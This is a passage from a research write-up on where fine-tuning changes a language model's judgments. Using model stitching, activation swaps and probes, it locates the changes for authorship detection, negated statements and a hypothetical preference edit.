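A few token positions accounted for most of the effect. For the dispositions, including or excluding the last token of the prompt made a large difference, while the tokens of the user's message usually mattered little. The important positions were the same in every training example. If the training questions for a preference edit all share one format, the edit could likewise store much of its change at the formatting tokens, and swapping only "kayak" and "horse" would miss that part of the change.

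Loos and Eberle found that the hybrids generally still wrote coherent text. In the formal-notation task, however, 17% to 41% of replies fell into repetitive loops when the fine-tuned model used the original's cache throughout, so damage from the swap may partly explain any loss of behaviour there. Models trained with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning relied less on their caches, so the results also depend on the training method.

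### Early weights and the positions after the text

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, varied both the cut and the positions. The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock scored each text by subtracting the log-probability of one answer from that of the other and averaging over both orders of the options, as with a preference margin. The statistic d′ measures how well this score separates the two kinds of text. Zero means chance performance, and a negative value means the model ranks them the wrong way round.

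Supervised fine-tuning made two open models worse at judging textbook summaries. In Apertus 1.5 8B, d′ fell from 0.43 to −0.04, and in OLMo 2 7B from −0.12 to −0.50. Laubrock then built hybrids of each model's original and fine-tuned versions, a procedure called model stitching. With the first eight of Apertus's 32 layers from the original and the rest from the fine-tuned model, d′ was 0.59, so the fine-tuned upper layers did not lower d′ without the fine-tuned lower ones. With the sources reversed, d′ was −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first six fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the whole decline.

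The weights responsible were therefore in the early layers, the opposite of what late override predicts. However, both Apertus hybrids fell outside the range of the two complete models. Replacing only the original's first layer with the fine-tuned one raised d′ to 0.73. Across all cuts, 6 of 18 Apertus hybrids and 4 of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids were reliably outside that range.

Laubrock checked the hybrids for damage in several ways. The hybrids predicted ordinary text fluently, and almost all of the hybrids stayed within or close to the expected range on a set of factual statements that both versions judged about equally well. But the models were far from chance on those statements and close to chance on the summaries, where a small disturbance can reorder the items. Laubrock points out that a better control would be a task near chance that fine-tuning had not affected. For a preference edit, the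 control would be pairs that both models rank the same way by a small margin.

### Evidence for a changed readout

Laubrock swapped vectors at selected positions to find where in the prompt the change was. At layer 16, giving the original Apertus the fine-tuned model's vectors for the text left d′ at 0.43. Giving it the fine-tuned vectors for the question and answer cue after the text lowered d′ to −0.42. In the other direction, the original's vectors at those later positions raised the fine-tuned model's d′ from −0.04 to 0.41, while the original's vectors for the text had almost no effect. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

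A changed readout predicts this result. The text corresponds to the words "kayak" and "horse", and the positions after it correspond to where the model forms its choice. If those later positions use the options differently after an edit, swapping the option vectors should not change the choice, but swapping the later vectors should. Probes also gave some support, since those trained on one version worked almost as well on the other at the text positions, but much less well at the answer position in the later layers. But on two of the three sets of texts, most of the probes already had the maximum score, so they could have missed a change.

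Exchanging the text vectors at layer 16 transferred nothing, but this is not conclusive because the later positions had already attended to the text in lower layers. When Laubrock repeated the exchange at twelve depths, the text vectors in the lower layers carried part of the change in Apertus but none in OLMo 2. From layer 14 onward, the positions after the text carried the change in both models. A stronger test, which Laubrock did not run, would exchange the text vectors at every layer up to some depth at once, so that the later positions never attend to the recipient's own version.

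Fine-tuning can also change how a model represents the text, as Laubrock's second task shows. In this task, the models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and fine-tuning improved their answers. In OLMo 2, inserting only the fine-tuned model's vectors for the statement into the original model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. The figure was still 75% when the statement came before the question, so fine-tuning had changed how the model encoded the statement regardless of the question. By layer 16, the positions after the statement carried nearly all of the improvement. In Apertus, inserting the statement's vectors never transferred more than 23%.

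An edit could change a preference in two ways. It might give the vectors at "kayak" and "horse" new evaluations that the original's late layers can use, which would be a mid-layer rewrite. Or it might leave those vectors the same and change how later positions use them. Swapping the vectors at all positions after the options, halfway through the network, would probably produce the new choice in both cases.

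### One edit, several cuts

The negated statements also show how much a conclusion can depend on the cut. Apertus had a d′ of −0.87 on them before fine-tuning and 4.15 after, the highest value possible with 300 pairs. The table gives the results of running the fine-tuned model's late layers on the original model's state.

| Cut after layer | d′ of the hybrid | Late effect on the original's state |
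|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.15 | 5.02 |
| 12 | 1.33 | 2.20 |
| 16 | −0.94 | −0.07 |

A researcher who tried only the cut after layer 8 would find the late layers sufficient, as under late override, while the cut after layer 16 alone would make the same model look like a mid-layer rewrite. Together, the cuts place most of the necessary change in layers 9 to 16. For a preference edit, the layers over which the late effect disappears would be a causal counterpart to the divergence layer, which is found by decoding.

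These layers can differ between tasks within one model. In Apertus, the change in authorship judgments built up over layers 3 to 8, though the same fine-tuning produced it. An edit that covers both policy and kayak questions may likewise have no single location, so it makes sense to run the cuts separately for each type of question.

### Training a new judgment

Laubrock also fine-tuned the original OLMo 2 with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 news texts with the correct author type. This more closely resembles a preference edit because it trains the model directly on a choice between two answers. On other news texts, d′ was 4.28, compared with −0.30 after training on the conversations alone. Probes trained on the original model worked almost as well on the fine-tuned one at the text positions, but not at the answer position in the later layers.

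The fine-tuned model's new answers seem to draw on something the original model already represented. Laubrock trained a probe to recognise AI-written news from the original model's vectors and applied it to short chat messages, where it tended to rank AI-written and human-written messages the wrong way round. The fine-tuned model made the same mistake, and its answers to individual messages correlated at 0.68 with the probe's scores. For models trained on random labels, the correlation was 0.04. The probe also predicted the fine-tuned model's answers better than simple classifiers based on word and letter sequences did.

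Training on random labels also changed the activations at the answer position considerably, but barely changed how well the model judged the texts. A large difference between the original and edited models at that position is therefore weak evidence of a new preference unless swapping the activations there also changes the choice. Laubrock examined these trained models with probes and did not build hybrids from them, so the evidence for a changed readout in this experiment still comes from decoding.
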